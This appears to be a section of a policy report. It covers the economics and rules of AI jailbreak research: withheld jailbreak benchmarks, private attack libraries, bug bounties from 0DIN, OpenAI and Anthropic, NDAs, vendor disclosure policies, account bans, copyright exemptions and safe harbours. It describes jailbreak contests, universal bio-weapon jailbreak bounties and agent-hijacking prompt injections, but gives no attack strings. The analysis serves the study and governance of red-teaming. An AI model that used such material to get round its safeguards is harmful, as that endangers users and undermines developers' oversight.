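MLCommons sells no guardrail or attack data, yet it released less than organizations that do, which suggests that commercial motives are not the main reason for withholding attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the reworked ones.

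MLCommons withholds the prompts, templates, code and even the names of the techniques. Maple and colleagues say that publication would make misuse easier and let developers train their models on the test. Lakera and Gray Swan give the same reasons. So withholding a benchmark's attacks is poor evidence that a company is doing it for money.

The misuse argument for secrecy is weaker for MLCommons than for the companies. MLCommons invented no attacks. It took its techniques from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions that attackers may also be able to find, though a tested, ready-made set would save them some work. The risk of overfitting explains the secrecy better, because a developer who knew which twelve techniques were in the test could train against those and ignore the rest.

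The comparison is imperfect because MLCommons is not free of commercial interests. The paper's co-authors include employees of Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Qualcomm. Companies that build models may want the public to see fewer attacks on them, and perhaps fewer detailed results. The benchmark does not break down each model's results by type of harm. Maple and colleagues say this is because their automated judge still makes too many mistakes for such fine comparisons, and they promise a breakdown once it improves.

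MLCommons differs from the companies more in how it uses the attacks than in how many it withholds. It keeps them for authorized auditors and trusted researchers, though so far the only outside check it mentions is a review of the attack code by one of its own member organizations. Unlike MLCommons, Gray Swan puts its attacks into a commercial guardrail and tells buyers that secrecy will give them an advantage over their competitors. Gray Swan may share all of MLCommons's worries about misuse and overfitting, but it also has a financial reason to keep its attacks private.

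### What an exclusive attack is worth

A simple model shows how strong that financial reason might be. Suppose a company earns f dollars a year from an attack that nobody else has. The income stops when someone else finds the attack and spreads it, which happens at a rate of h per year, or when a model update stops it from working, at a rate of p per year. The chance that the income is still coming in after t years is then e^(−(h+p)t). If the company discounts future money at a rate of r, the value of all the income it can expect is

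V = f / (r + h + p).

With f = $40,000, r = 0.1, h = 0.9 and p = 1.0, the attack is worth $20,000. The secret lasts a little over six months on average. The table shows how the value changes with the other two rates.

| | Updates rarely close it (p = 0.2) | p = 1.0 | Updates close it quickly (p = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely rediscovered (h = 0.3) | $66,700 | $28,600 | $9,100 |
| h = 0.9 | $33,300 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
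| Often rediscovered (h = 3.0) | $12,100 | $9,800 | $5,600 |

These inputs are invented, but Gray Swan's 2026 contest gives a rough idea of p. The benchmark attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the time, so at most a little over a third of the attacks that worked on the old model still worked on the new one. One update like that each year gives a p of about 1.0, and two give about 2.1. On open-weight models p is much lower, because many people never replace their copy.

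The contest provides less evidence about h. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. In each of four groups, every attack came from one contestant. The attacks in the fifth came from nine people, perhaps because they all knew the same older trick. This fits a low rate of rediscovery for most attacks and a high one for a few, but five groups over three weeks is very little data.

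Reporting an attack to the developer can destroy most of its value. Anthropic took less than three weeks to block the technique that Amazon's researchers found. At that speed, p is about 17, and the attack in the example is worth about $2,200 instead of $20,000. A company that depends on exclusive attacks would therefore lose almost nine-tenths of their value by reporting them, unless the developer paid for the report. Gray Swan shares attacks with developers, but some of them are its customers.

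Publishing an attack can bring a company customers, staff and credit, whose total value is R. A company that must either publish now or stay silent should publish if R is more than V, which is $20,000 in the example. Publishing the 2023 attack from Carnegie Mellon was probably worth far more than that to the people who founded Gray Swan, while one more jailbreak of a familiar type would earn hardly any attention. The model therefore predicts that companies will publish their most surprising attacks and keep the routine ones private.

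A company can also wait and publish after an update has blocked the attack. Suppose it would still get full credit, but none if somebody else published first. Waiting is then worth (f + pR) / (r + h + p), which is more than publishing now is worth as long as R is below f / (r + h), or $40,000 here. If R is $30,000, publishing now is worth $30,000 and waiting is worth $35,000. Publishing only after a fix is normally the responsible choice, and in this example it is also the more profitable one, so an outsider who sees a company do it learns little about its motive.

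The least realistic number in the example is f. Gray Swan's $40,000 prize pool came to less than $5 per successful attack. Even if the whole pool had gone to the 60 or so successes against Claude Opus 4.5, each would have cost about $700. These figures leave out staff and computing, but a rival who can get similar attacks so cheaply won't pay much for any one of them. Contestants also kept finding new attacks at a roughly steady rate until the end. Very few single attacks can be worth $40,000 a year, so companies mostly have to sell access to a library that they keep refilling.

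Gray Swan hopes to run a contest like this every quarter. If each one added 2,679 attacks to such a library, and h and p together still removed them at a rate of 1.9 a year, the library would level off at about 5,600 attacks and get 85% of the way there in the first year. Madrona writes that Gray Swan's advantage "grows every quarter the Arena keeps running", but in the model the library soon stops growing. Old attacks may still be useful for training, which would support Madrona's claim. If the contests stopped, half of the library would be out of date in less than five months.

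### What buyers of attack data get

Customers who pay for a private library, or for a threat feed like the one 0DIN sells, can rarely compare it with another, though research on ordinary threat intelligence suggests that they should try. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the paid feeds of two leading vendors, which list signs of an attack such as suspicious internet addresses and files. The feeds had almost no entries in common, and even for hacking groups that both vendors said they were tracking, only a few per cent matched.

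A small overlap between feeds suggests that each one misses most attacks, though a vendor could present it as good news because customers get information they would not find elsewhere. Suppose two companies each hold 1,000 attacks, drawn independently from the same pool, and have 30 in common. Each company has 3% of the other's attacks, so it probably has about 3% of the pool, which would then contain about 33,000 attacks. If the companies search in different places, the overlap will understate their coverage.

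Buyers of AI attacks would also have to decide when two attacks count as the same. Prompts are easy to reword, so two libraries could contain all the same tricks without sharing a single attack string. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their contest into just 27 strategies. If a competitor's attacks fell into the same 27, the claim that Gray Swan's attacks are unpublished would still be true but would matter much less.

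It would be more useful to train a guardrail on each library and test it on attacks from the other. If both guardrails did well, the libraries would be close substitutes, and customers could choose the cheaper one. If both did badly, customers would have good reason to buy both libraries and to worry about attacks missing from both. The UK AI Security Institute is well placed to run this test because it has all the data from Gray Swan's 2026 contest and its researchers helped write Lakera's benchmark.

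Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed customers of paid feeds, who cared less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time. Buyers of AI security may well feel the same. If so, a company that sells guardrails would lose little by publishing more of its attacks, because its customers would mainly be paying for someone else to deal with the problem.

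## Bug bounties and the contracts that come with them

Someone who finds an attack can also sell it through a bug bounty. Mozilla's 0DIN buys attacks on other companies' AI models, much as older programmes bought software flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some attacks on their own models. In return, finders usually have to keep the attack secret. For jailbreaks, neither 0DIN nor OpenAI gives an end date for this duty.

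### From abstract to advisory

Under the terms that 0DIN last updated on October 2, 2026, a submission goes through six steps.

1. Abstract: the finder sends a short summary and a list of the affected models. Within three business days, 0DIN replies with whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it would pay.
2. Validation: the finder sends the full details and keeps them confidential while 0DIN checks them, which normally takes up to two weeks.
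3. Contract: if the two sides agree on terms, the finder must stay silent until 0DIN publishes.
4. Payment: 0DIN pays within 30 days of the agreement, once it has seen government photo identification.
5. Vendor notice: 0DIN tries to send the affected company an overview. The company can then ask for the full report.
6. Publication: 0DIN publishes an advisory and credits the finder, who may choose to stay anonymous.

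The abstract is optional, but it lets the finder learn the likely price before revealing the details, which eases the problem Miller had in selling exploits. It helps less with a jailbreak whose summary would reveal the whole method.

A finder who dislikes the final offer can apparently reject it and publish, since only people who sign a contract must stay silent after validation. However, 0DIN also gets permission to use all submissions, with no exception for those that never reach a contract, so a finder who rejects the offer may have given 0DIN an attack without being paid.

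Bounties range from up to $500 for a low-severity flaw to up to $15,000 for a severe one, and jailbreaks are mostly at the low end. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and $15,000 for extracting a closed model's internal parameters. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* places attacks that work on models from different providers in a higher tier, at $2,500. If two people report the same flaw within a week, they split the bounty, provided the flaw is of medium severity or worse.

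People who sell attacks to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI models, cannot have a business relationship with Mozilla or with the company whose model they attacked. For example, a student with a part-time contract at OpenAI could not sell 0DIN an attack on GPT-5.5.

### When a flaw becomes public

0DIN sets a deadline for flaws in applications, which start with a prompt injection and end with the application doing something unauthorized, such as leaking a user's data. A company that answers 0DIN's notice gets up to 120 days to fix the problem before publication. If 0DIN cannot reach the company after three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within another 30 days, or about six weeks in total. Giving more time to companies that respond is a sensible way to encourage replies.

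0DIN sets no deadline for publishing flaws in models. It publishes a flaw once it decides, in its "sole discretion", that the flaw "no longer materially impacts mainstream models".

There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently. The maker of an email assistant can remove its access to some data or require the user's approval before it sends anything. A jailbreak may work on a dozen companies' models, and no single company can fix them all. If 0DIN published after 120 days regardless, the jailbreak might still work on half of them.

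But 0DIN does not define "mainstream". Its scope page lists more than 40 models, including BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022. If an attack had to stop working on all of them, 0DIN might never publish anything. It evidently reads the term more narrowly, because an index on its site lists 31 disclosures, all but one about models rather than applications.

Old attacks do stop working on new models, sometimes quickly. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 0DIN ran its whole catalogue of jailbreaks against three successive Anthropic models. There were 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and only 11 on Fable 5, although Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing. If every attack that worked on a newer model had also worked on the one before it, 70% of the attacks survived the first update and about 12% of those survived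 the second.

A jailbreak might stay secret for one model release or for several, and the finder cannot know in advance which it will be. By the time 0DIN publishes the attack, it should be mostly harmless. This makes publication safe but much less useful as a warning to people who relied on the vulnerable models in the meantime.

### The same reports as products

0DIN has a commercial interest in how long the secrecy lasts. Its staff turn suitable reports into probes, which are tests that run an attack against a model and check the response. Customers can run the probes through 0DIN's scanner, or buy them in packs to use with their own tools, along with a threat feed. 0DIN also sells SusFactor, a guardrail that it trained on thousands of attacks from the bounty programme. One report can therefore improve several products, but the terms promise the finder only the bounty.

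In spring 2026 Mozilla made the scanner free and open source. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the release included 179 "community probes" and six more drawn exclusively from the bounty library. Mozilla withheld nearly 500 probes for attacks that 0DIN had not yet disclosed. Paid-edition customers can use those probes, which Mozilla advertises as advance notice of techniques "before they're publicly known".

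Mozilla said it released its tools because keeping them private would make 0DIN slightly stronger and the rest of the internet weaker. The same argument seems to apply to the 500 private probes, but many of those attacks presumably still work, so publishing them could do harm. The probes are also the paid edition's main advantage over the free one.

Private probes outnumbered the disclosures in 0DIN's index by about sixteen to one. This comparison is rough, since the index may be incomplete and one report might produce several probes, but it suggests that most of what 0DIN buys stays private for a long time.

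When 0DIN publishes an attack, its customers lose their head start on it. 0DIN therefore decides when part of its own product becomes free, and its terms do not require it to explain a delay. ZDI was in a similar position before it set a deadline for software makers. There is no public evidence that 0DIN has delayed an advisory to please customers, but outsiders could not easily tell if it had.

To its credit, 0DIN tries to notify the affected developers, which a company interested only in exclusivity would avoid. It also promised to keep releasing some of its new probes for free.

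### What developers pay for

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. The program covers prompt injections that hijack a victim's AI agent at least half the time, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI will not pay for results such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat information anyone could find with a search engine.

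OpenAI runs private campaigns for some dangerous jailbreaks. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical weapons risks, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. A similar campaign for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 used five biology questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and raised the top reward to $50,000.

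Anyone can apply to these campaigns, but OpenAI chooses who gets in, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) both summarize the agreement the same way: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." This broad wording covers the attack string and the model's dangerous answers, which almost everyone would want kept private, but also the fact that an attack succeeded and anything OpenAI wrote back about it.

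Anthropic's public bounty, under a policy from May 2026, covers its infrastructure and code. It too excludes jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to report by email but doesn't offer to pay for. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but tells them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability "until you have received written confirmation from us". It sets itself no deadline for confirming, though it refers researchers to the general disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, the company that hosts the programme. It's unclear whether the rule against disclosure covers jailbreaks sent by email, since they fall outside the programme.

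In 2024, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safety system it had not yet released. In February 2025, it ran an eight-level jailbreak challenge in which 339 people took part and four teams won a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced that the top reward had been raised to $25,000, again for invited researchers only. Anthropic later had the participants test Claude Opus 4. The announcement does not give the confidentiality terms. People without an invitation can report universal jailbreaks related to biological threats through Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* form, which mentions no reward. In July 2026, Anthropic also started taking reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks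 for Fable 5 through HackerOne.

In their public programmes, OpenAI pays for attacks that hurt its users, and Anthropic pays for flaws in ordinary software. Both reserve their large jailbreak rewards for people they have vetted and for the worst kinds of harm. 0DIN pays for good jailbreaks that fall short of catastrophic harm.

### A student with one jailbreak

Suppose a graduate student writes a jailbreak by hand that works on current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nobody has published anything like it, and the student has not tried it on questions about biological weapons. The student could write a paper, sign a contract with 0DIN, apply to OpenAI's private bounty or enter a contest with the same rules as Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge.

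| Route | Money | Credit | Delay before the details are public | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | None | Author of the paper | None required, or 45 to 90 days to warn developers first | The student and any co-authors |
| 0DIN contract | Probably $500 to $2,500 | Name in 0DIN's advisory and on its leaderboard | No limit | 0DIN |
| OpenAI's private bounty | $50,000 for full success, perhaps something for partial success | No promise of public credit | No stated end | OpenAI |
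| Contest | Perhaps $300, with a chance of more | Place on a leaderboard | Up to 59 days | The student, once the embargo ends |

To win the $50,000, the student has to be accepted into the programme and then beat the whole biology challenge. If 0DIN would pay $2,500, the private bounty is worth more on average only if the chance of winning is above 5%. The NDA also binds participants who win nothing, so a student who tests the jailbreak in the programme and fails might have trouble publishing it later, unless the contract exempts what participants already knew.

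The contest estimate uses an example from Gray Swan's rules. Contestants shared $15,000 for successful attacks in the first two weeks, so each of 3,000 successes would earn $5. A transferable jailbreak that succeeded on 60 combinations of model and task would then earn $300. But up to 15,000 successes could count under the rules, and at that number the same 60 would earn $60. Gray Swan did not pay out totals under $100 until the contestant had earned more in later contests. The larger prizes went to people near the top of the leaderboards and to the first person to complete all of a week's tasks on a model.

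The challenge ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, and the embargo on sharing attacks lasted another 30 days, so someone who succeeded on the first day had to wait 59 days. A conscientious researcher would wait about that long anyway after warning a developer. Unlike 0DIN's contract, the embargo also has an end date the student can plan a paper around.

However, contestants had to write every attack by hand, which would exclude academic work that uses a program to search for jailbreaks, as Carnegie Mellon's did in 2023.

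The order in which the student acts affects which options remain open. The student can no longer sell the jailbreak to 0DIN after publishing it, because 0DIN buys only non-public flaws. Signing with 0DIN bars the student from publishing until 0DIN does, and probably from entering a contest, because Gray Swan's general terms make entrants promise that they have no conflicting obligations and are not disclosing anyone else's confidential information. Entering the contest first and publishing afterwards causes the fewest problems. The student could also send 0DIN an abstract, learn the price within three business days and then decide.

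For most students with a result this good, publishing a paper is the best choice. A well-received paper can help them get a job worth far more than $2,500, and a contract with no end date could leave them without the paper when they apply. One co-author's contract could also hold up the paper for the whole group. But if the jailbreak is a small variation on a known trick that no good conference would accept, the student gives up very little by selling it to 0DIN.

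### Do bounties buy silence?

A bounty programme could pay for a report without requiring open-ended secrecy. 0DIN nearly does this for application flaws, which it buys expecting them to become public within months. So the criticism that bounties buy silence is reasonable, at least for jailbreak contracts, because a finder who might have gone public tells one company instead, and that company decides when the public finds out.

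In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic defends its programme on the grounds that it brings in jailbreaks that might have been left "unreported, sold, or otherwise shared". The phrase "otherwise shared" could include publication. Anthropic also writes that its main aim is to limit the availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks, so some of the secrecy is deliberate. Limiting availability is a good aim for techniques that could help someone make a biological weapon.

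The defence is also convincing for the routine jailbreaks that 0DIN buys. The most prolific contributor on its leaderboard has made 157 submissions, far more than anyone would have written up as papers. 0DIN pays $500 to $1,000 for each jailbreak, which is too little to draw many researchers away from academic publishing. Most of its finders probably had no plan to publish, and without the bounty the developers would never have heard from them. 0DIN also tries to contact each affected developer, so the finder doesn't have to report the same jailbreak several times.

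Most people who take part in bounty programmes earn nothing from them. Anthropic's 2025 challenge paid out $55,000, or about $160 per participant, but four teams received all of it. If OpenAI's private programme has a similar success rate, most of the people under its NDA receive no payment for staying silent.

The strongest objection to confidentiality is that it can also hide facts that would not help an attacker. Even if a prompt that unlocks advice on biological weapons stays secret, it would be useful to know how many people found one and how long the developer took to block it. Anthropic released a little of this information in the same 2025 report, where it said that the bounty and other red teaming had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that it had found effective remedies for them. Participants in OpenAI's programme cannot reveal even that much without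 permission, so the public depends on OpenAI to report its own failures.

Secrecy can also keep other developers from learning about a flaw they could fix. A universal jailbreak that works on GPT-5.6 may also work on Claude or Gemini. Anthropic's public policy allows researchers to report similar vulnerabilities to other organizations. OpenAI's public summaries of its NDA don't mention such an exception. Unless the NDA itself contains one, a participant who beats the biology challenge has to rely on OpenAI to warn its competitors.

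## How AI developers control research on their own and rival models

Most people who attack AI systems never sign a bounty contract. A developer still has some control over them, because they must accept its terms to open an account and use its models. It has much more control over its own employees, who need permission to publish.

### Where an outsider can send a report

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They took the vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists, which cover large models, apps built on them, and data-science tools. They then searched bug bounty platforms, the web and each vendor's own site for a disclosure policy.

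Researchers found no way to report a flaw to 96 of 264 vendors (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% took reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Makers of large models did better, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a reporting channel.

The percentages for particular kinds of attack are out of much smaller totals. Eleven policies mention jailbreaks, and three of those accept jailbreak reports. That is 27% of the policies that mention jailbreaks, but only about 1% of all vendors.

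| Type of flaw | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the attacker shouldn't see | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 of the 264 vendors (17%) proactive because these vendors tell researchers which AI reports they want. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, explain this in detail. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, mostly list AI products or flaws. The other eight, including OpenAI, sent AI reports to a separate channel that paid nothing.

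The largest group is the 115 silent vendors (44%), whose policies were never updated for AI. They may still act on a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, does not mention AI flaws in its policy but has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

The remaining 103 vendors (39%) are classed as restrictive, which is a little harsh because only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and many of these are probably young firms that have not yet set one up. The categories also can't be exact, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse total 53, but only 48 vendors have policies that mention AI.

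The data end in August 2025, and policies have changed since. OpenAI, for example, now pays for some reports of safety problems that, according to its *Safety Bug Bounty*, don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, so it no longer fits the profile that Piao and colleagues gave it.

### Calling an attack a limitation

Vendors that exclude jailbreaks mostly argue that a jailbreak isn't a security flaw. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI said that such problems are not separate flaws it can fix directly. Across all kinds of AI flaw, Piao and colleagues found seven vendors that excluded reports because the model was behaving as expected, and eight that wanted proof of real harm.

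These arguments are reasonable, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes a similar one about prompt injection. But a vendor also benefits from calling an attack a product limitation, because it then owes no bounty, sets no deadline for a fix and publishes no advisory. OpenAI assigns entries for its own products in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, and leaves out jailbreaks, so a customer who checks the catalogue before buying will find OpenAI's software flaws but not even its most serious jailbreaks.

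Vendors treat model extraction differently, and nine of the ten policies that mention it accept reports of it. Extraction also works by sending a model queries, but it harms the vendor, whose model might be worth billions. Google cites its intellectual property as the reason for accepting these reports. Vendors seem keenest to hear about attacks that could cost them money. But extraction is also often easier to block than a jailbreak, and easier to verify, because the vendor can compare the stolen details with the real ones. Vendors probably accept these reports for both reasons.

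If a vendor says a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability, a researcher has no obvious reason to keep it quiet while the vendor decides what to do. The vendor could reply that publishing a jailbreak is dangerous because nobody can fix it. Excluding jailbreaks as low risk would then be hard to justify, yet four vendors gave low risk as a reason for excluding some AI flaws.

Vendors' policies poorly match the problems that reach the news. Piao and colleagues examined about 320 reported incidents involving companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of the 264 vendors accepted reports of such problems. Journalists supply much of the incident data and may prefer stories about offensive chatbots, so the true mismatch could be smaller.

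### Terms of service and account bans

Many developers that won't accept jailbreak reports also forbid people to look for jailbreaks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found such bans in the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others. Developers can threaten to sue anyone who breaks the terms, or close their account, sometimes without giving a reason or allowing an appeal.

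A developer's ban on jailbreaking its models deters publication more than it deters attacks. A researcher who jailbreaks a model in private may never attract attention, but publishing a paper identifies them to the developer, and they then risk losing an account that the rest of their work depends on. A criminal using the same jailbreak doesn't publish it and can open another account under a false name.

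Longpre and colleagues know of researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public interest research. They give few details, to protect the people involved. In the best-documented case, the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney banned Southen repeatedly and kept the subscription fees. Southen opened new accounts, finished the work and published it with the psychologist Gary Marcus.

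Bans can also influence what goes into a paper. One jailbreak study left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiment, partly because Ernie was built for Chinese and partly because Baidu had suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. If other researchers react the same way, a developer that bans attackers quickly will look safer than it is, because fewer papers will report attacks on its models.

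Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that some of them chose milder attacks to avoid trouble, and some shared their findings only with close contacts. Many preferred to attack Meta's Llama, which they could run on their own computers without an account. These reports come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who wanted the rules changed. But the conversations left out anyone the rules had scared off completely, so the reports may understate the problem.

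In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, three of the same authors (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) later made a stronger charge, that companies implicitly threaten to ban researchers who expose safety flaws. The terms do allow such bans, but many researchers have published attacks on OpenAI's models without reporting any trouble, and Longpre and colleagues say OpenAI's enforcement is often lax. Uncertainty about enforcement may do more harm than the bans, since a student with one account may avoid a risk that a professor with money and a reputation can take.

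### An exemption from copyright law

Some researchers also worried about copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law from 1998, forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress was mainly concerned with piracy, but copyright also covers software, so a developer might argue that a jailbreak violates this law by circumventing its model's safeguards. Researchers could face a lawsuit, and wilful violations for commercial gain can be crimes, which would put a company that sells attacks at greater risk than an academic.

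Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from Section 1201's ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, the bounty company HackerOne and a group of academics asked for it to cover other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), opponents, including copyright owners and an app industry group, argued that the exemption was too broad, that it was too early to make such rules for AI, and that the petitioners hadn't shown that the research involved circumventing anything.

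The Office recommended refusing the exemption, but its reasoning mostly favored researchers. It concluded that getting past the three barriers they had complained about probably didn't violate section 1201.

- Accounts: someone who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with valid details, which most courts that have considered the question do not count as circumvention.
- Rate limits: these restrict how often people can use a model, not whether they can get access to it.
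- Safeguards: a jailbreak is a prompt like any other, and the model processes it in the same way. The safeguards also don't control access to the model, since countless ordinary prompts pass through them.

The Office concluded that the companies' terms of service, and their enforcement, were the real obstacle to research. An exemption from copyright law would not require a company to reopen a researcher's account. The Office also worried that granting an exemption would wrongly suggest that researchers without one were breaking the law.

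Another government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreaks. It argued that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention. This may be right, because those instructions could be copyrighted text that the developer tried to keep private, whereas a jailbreak that produces an offensive poem doesn't give access to anything.

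The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the office's refusal as good news because of the reasoning behind it. That reasoning should reassure most people who write jailbreaks, but it doesn't bind a court and would not protect someone who broke into a developer's login system.

The Office also noted that nobody had given a concrete example of research that section 1201 had stopped. This is some evidence that researchers overestimated the risk, although people who drop a project out of fear rarely write about it.

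The next round began in June 2026, when the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) invited petitions. The Office published its proposed rules on October 28. If it keeps to the last round's timetable, it will make its recommendations in autumn 2027.

### Safe harbours, proposed and adopted

The main obstacle to testing models is the developers' own terms of service, so developers could remove it themselves. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked them to protect anyone who tests a model in good faith and follows the company's disclosure rules. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue these testers. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts.

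In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. This limit would stop a developer from using the safe harbour to delay publication indefinitely.

Developers could object that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues propose judging people by what they did, so anyone who sold stolen data or published an attack immediately would have broken the rules and lost the protection. They also suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers for account access in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Developers that didn't want to give up this control could instead offer an independent appeal after a ban.

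The proposal addresses commercial motives in two ways. Developers would promise not to use their own interests as a reason for restricting research, and they would not have the final say on who had acted in good faith. In 2024 both Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for their own "sole discretion", so either company, if embarrassed by a paper, could have decided afterwards that its author had acted in bad faith.

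OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft, but progress elsewhere was slow. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. In the Edinburgh study of 264 vendors, about two-thirds of the 48 policies that mentioned AI had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the 120 that did not. In total, about 54 vendors, or a fifth of the 264, had such a clause, and many of these clauses may cover only ordinary security research.

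HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action against it, and relax some of their terms of service. They also promise to support researchers if a third party sues. These commitments go further than the US Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says that policy doesn't necessarily cover all research on AI (quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

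HackerOne's safe harbour is voluntary, available only to its customers, and covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. That is a serious gap, because so many products run on another company's model. Suppose a bank adopts the safe harbour for a chatbot built on Claude. A researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot is protected from the bank, but the bank can't promise anything on Anthropic's behalf. Testing whether the jailbreak also works on Claude directly would fall under Anthropic's terms.

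When CyberScoop described Anthropic's terms in January 2026, they defined good-faith research fairly narrowly, as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability to report. Read strictly, this would exclude a security company that planned to add the attack to its own products, and perhaps an academic who mainly wanted to publish a paper. Anthropic probably didn't mean to exclude academics, since it supports researchers' right to publish, but researchers have to rely on Anthropic to interpret the wording generously.

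### DeepMind's publication review

Developers' own researchers have access to the models and need no safe harbour, but their employers can stop them from publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had tightened its rules on publishing research. Seven current and former scientists there told the newspaper about a stricter review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

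DeepMind also held back papers that compared its Gemini models unfavourably with rivals, according to the same sources. One employee said the company had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT. This was apparently to avoid seeming "hostile", according to ITdaily's summary of the story, *Gemini Above All*.

A person close to DeepMind denied this, telling the Financial Times that DeepMind didn't block papers on security flaws and routinely published them under a policy of responsible, or coordinated, disclosure. DeepMind itself said more generally that it remained committed to publishing research. The two accounts of the ChatGPT paper are hard to reconcile, and both come from people the newspaper didn't name. Perhaps managers objected to how the paper was written, or delayed it so long that its authors considered it blocked.

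A six-month embargo on a paper about an attack is two to four times as long as the 45 to 90 days that a major security conference expects authors to give a company before publishing. By the time the embargo ends, the developer may have replaced the model, and the paper would then be of little use as a warning.

Google could gain from publishing a rival's flaws, but OpenAI also has people who can find flaws in Gemini. As an invented example, suppose publishing an attack on a rival gives a developer 2 points in credit and attention and takes 5 from the rival through embarrassment. If both developers publish, each ends up 3 points worse off than if both had kept quiet. A developer that publishes first gains 2 points once, then loses 3 in every later round as both developers keep publishing. It will keep quiet if it values a gain in the next round at 40% or more of the same gain now. Rivals could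 therefore end up protecting each other's reputations without agreeing to do so.

The employee's account fits this explanation better than a fear of misuse. If DeepMind had mainly been worried about misuse, it could have warned OpenAI and published after a fix. If it did warn OpenAI, withholding the paper may have done ChatGPT's users little harm, but developers of other models with the same weakness would not have learned about it.

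Sometimes a company acts on a flaw in another company's model but leaves its own researchers out of the public account. Amazon did this after its researchers got past some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. It had a further reason not to embarrass Anthropic in public because it is a major investor in the company, according to a separate item in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

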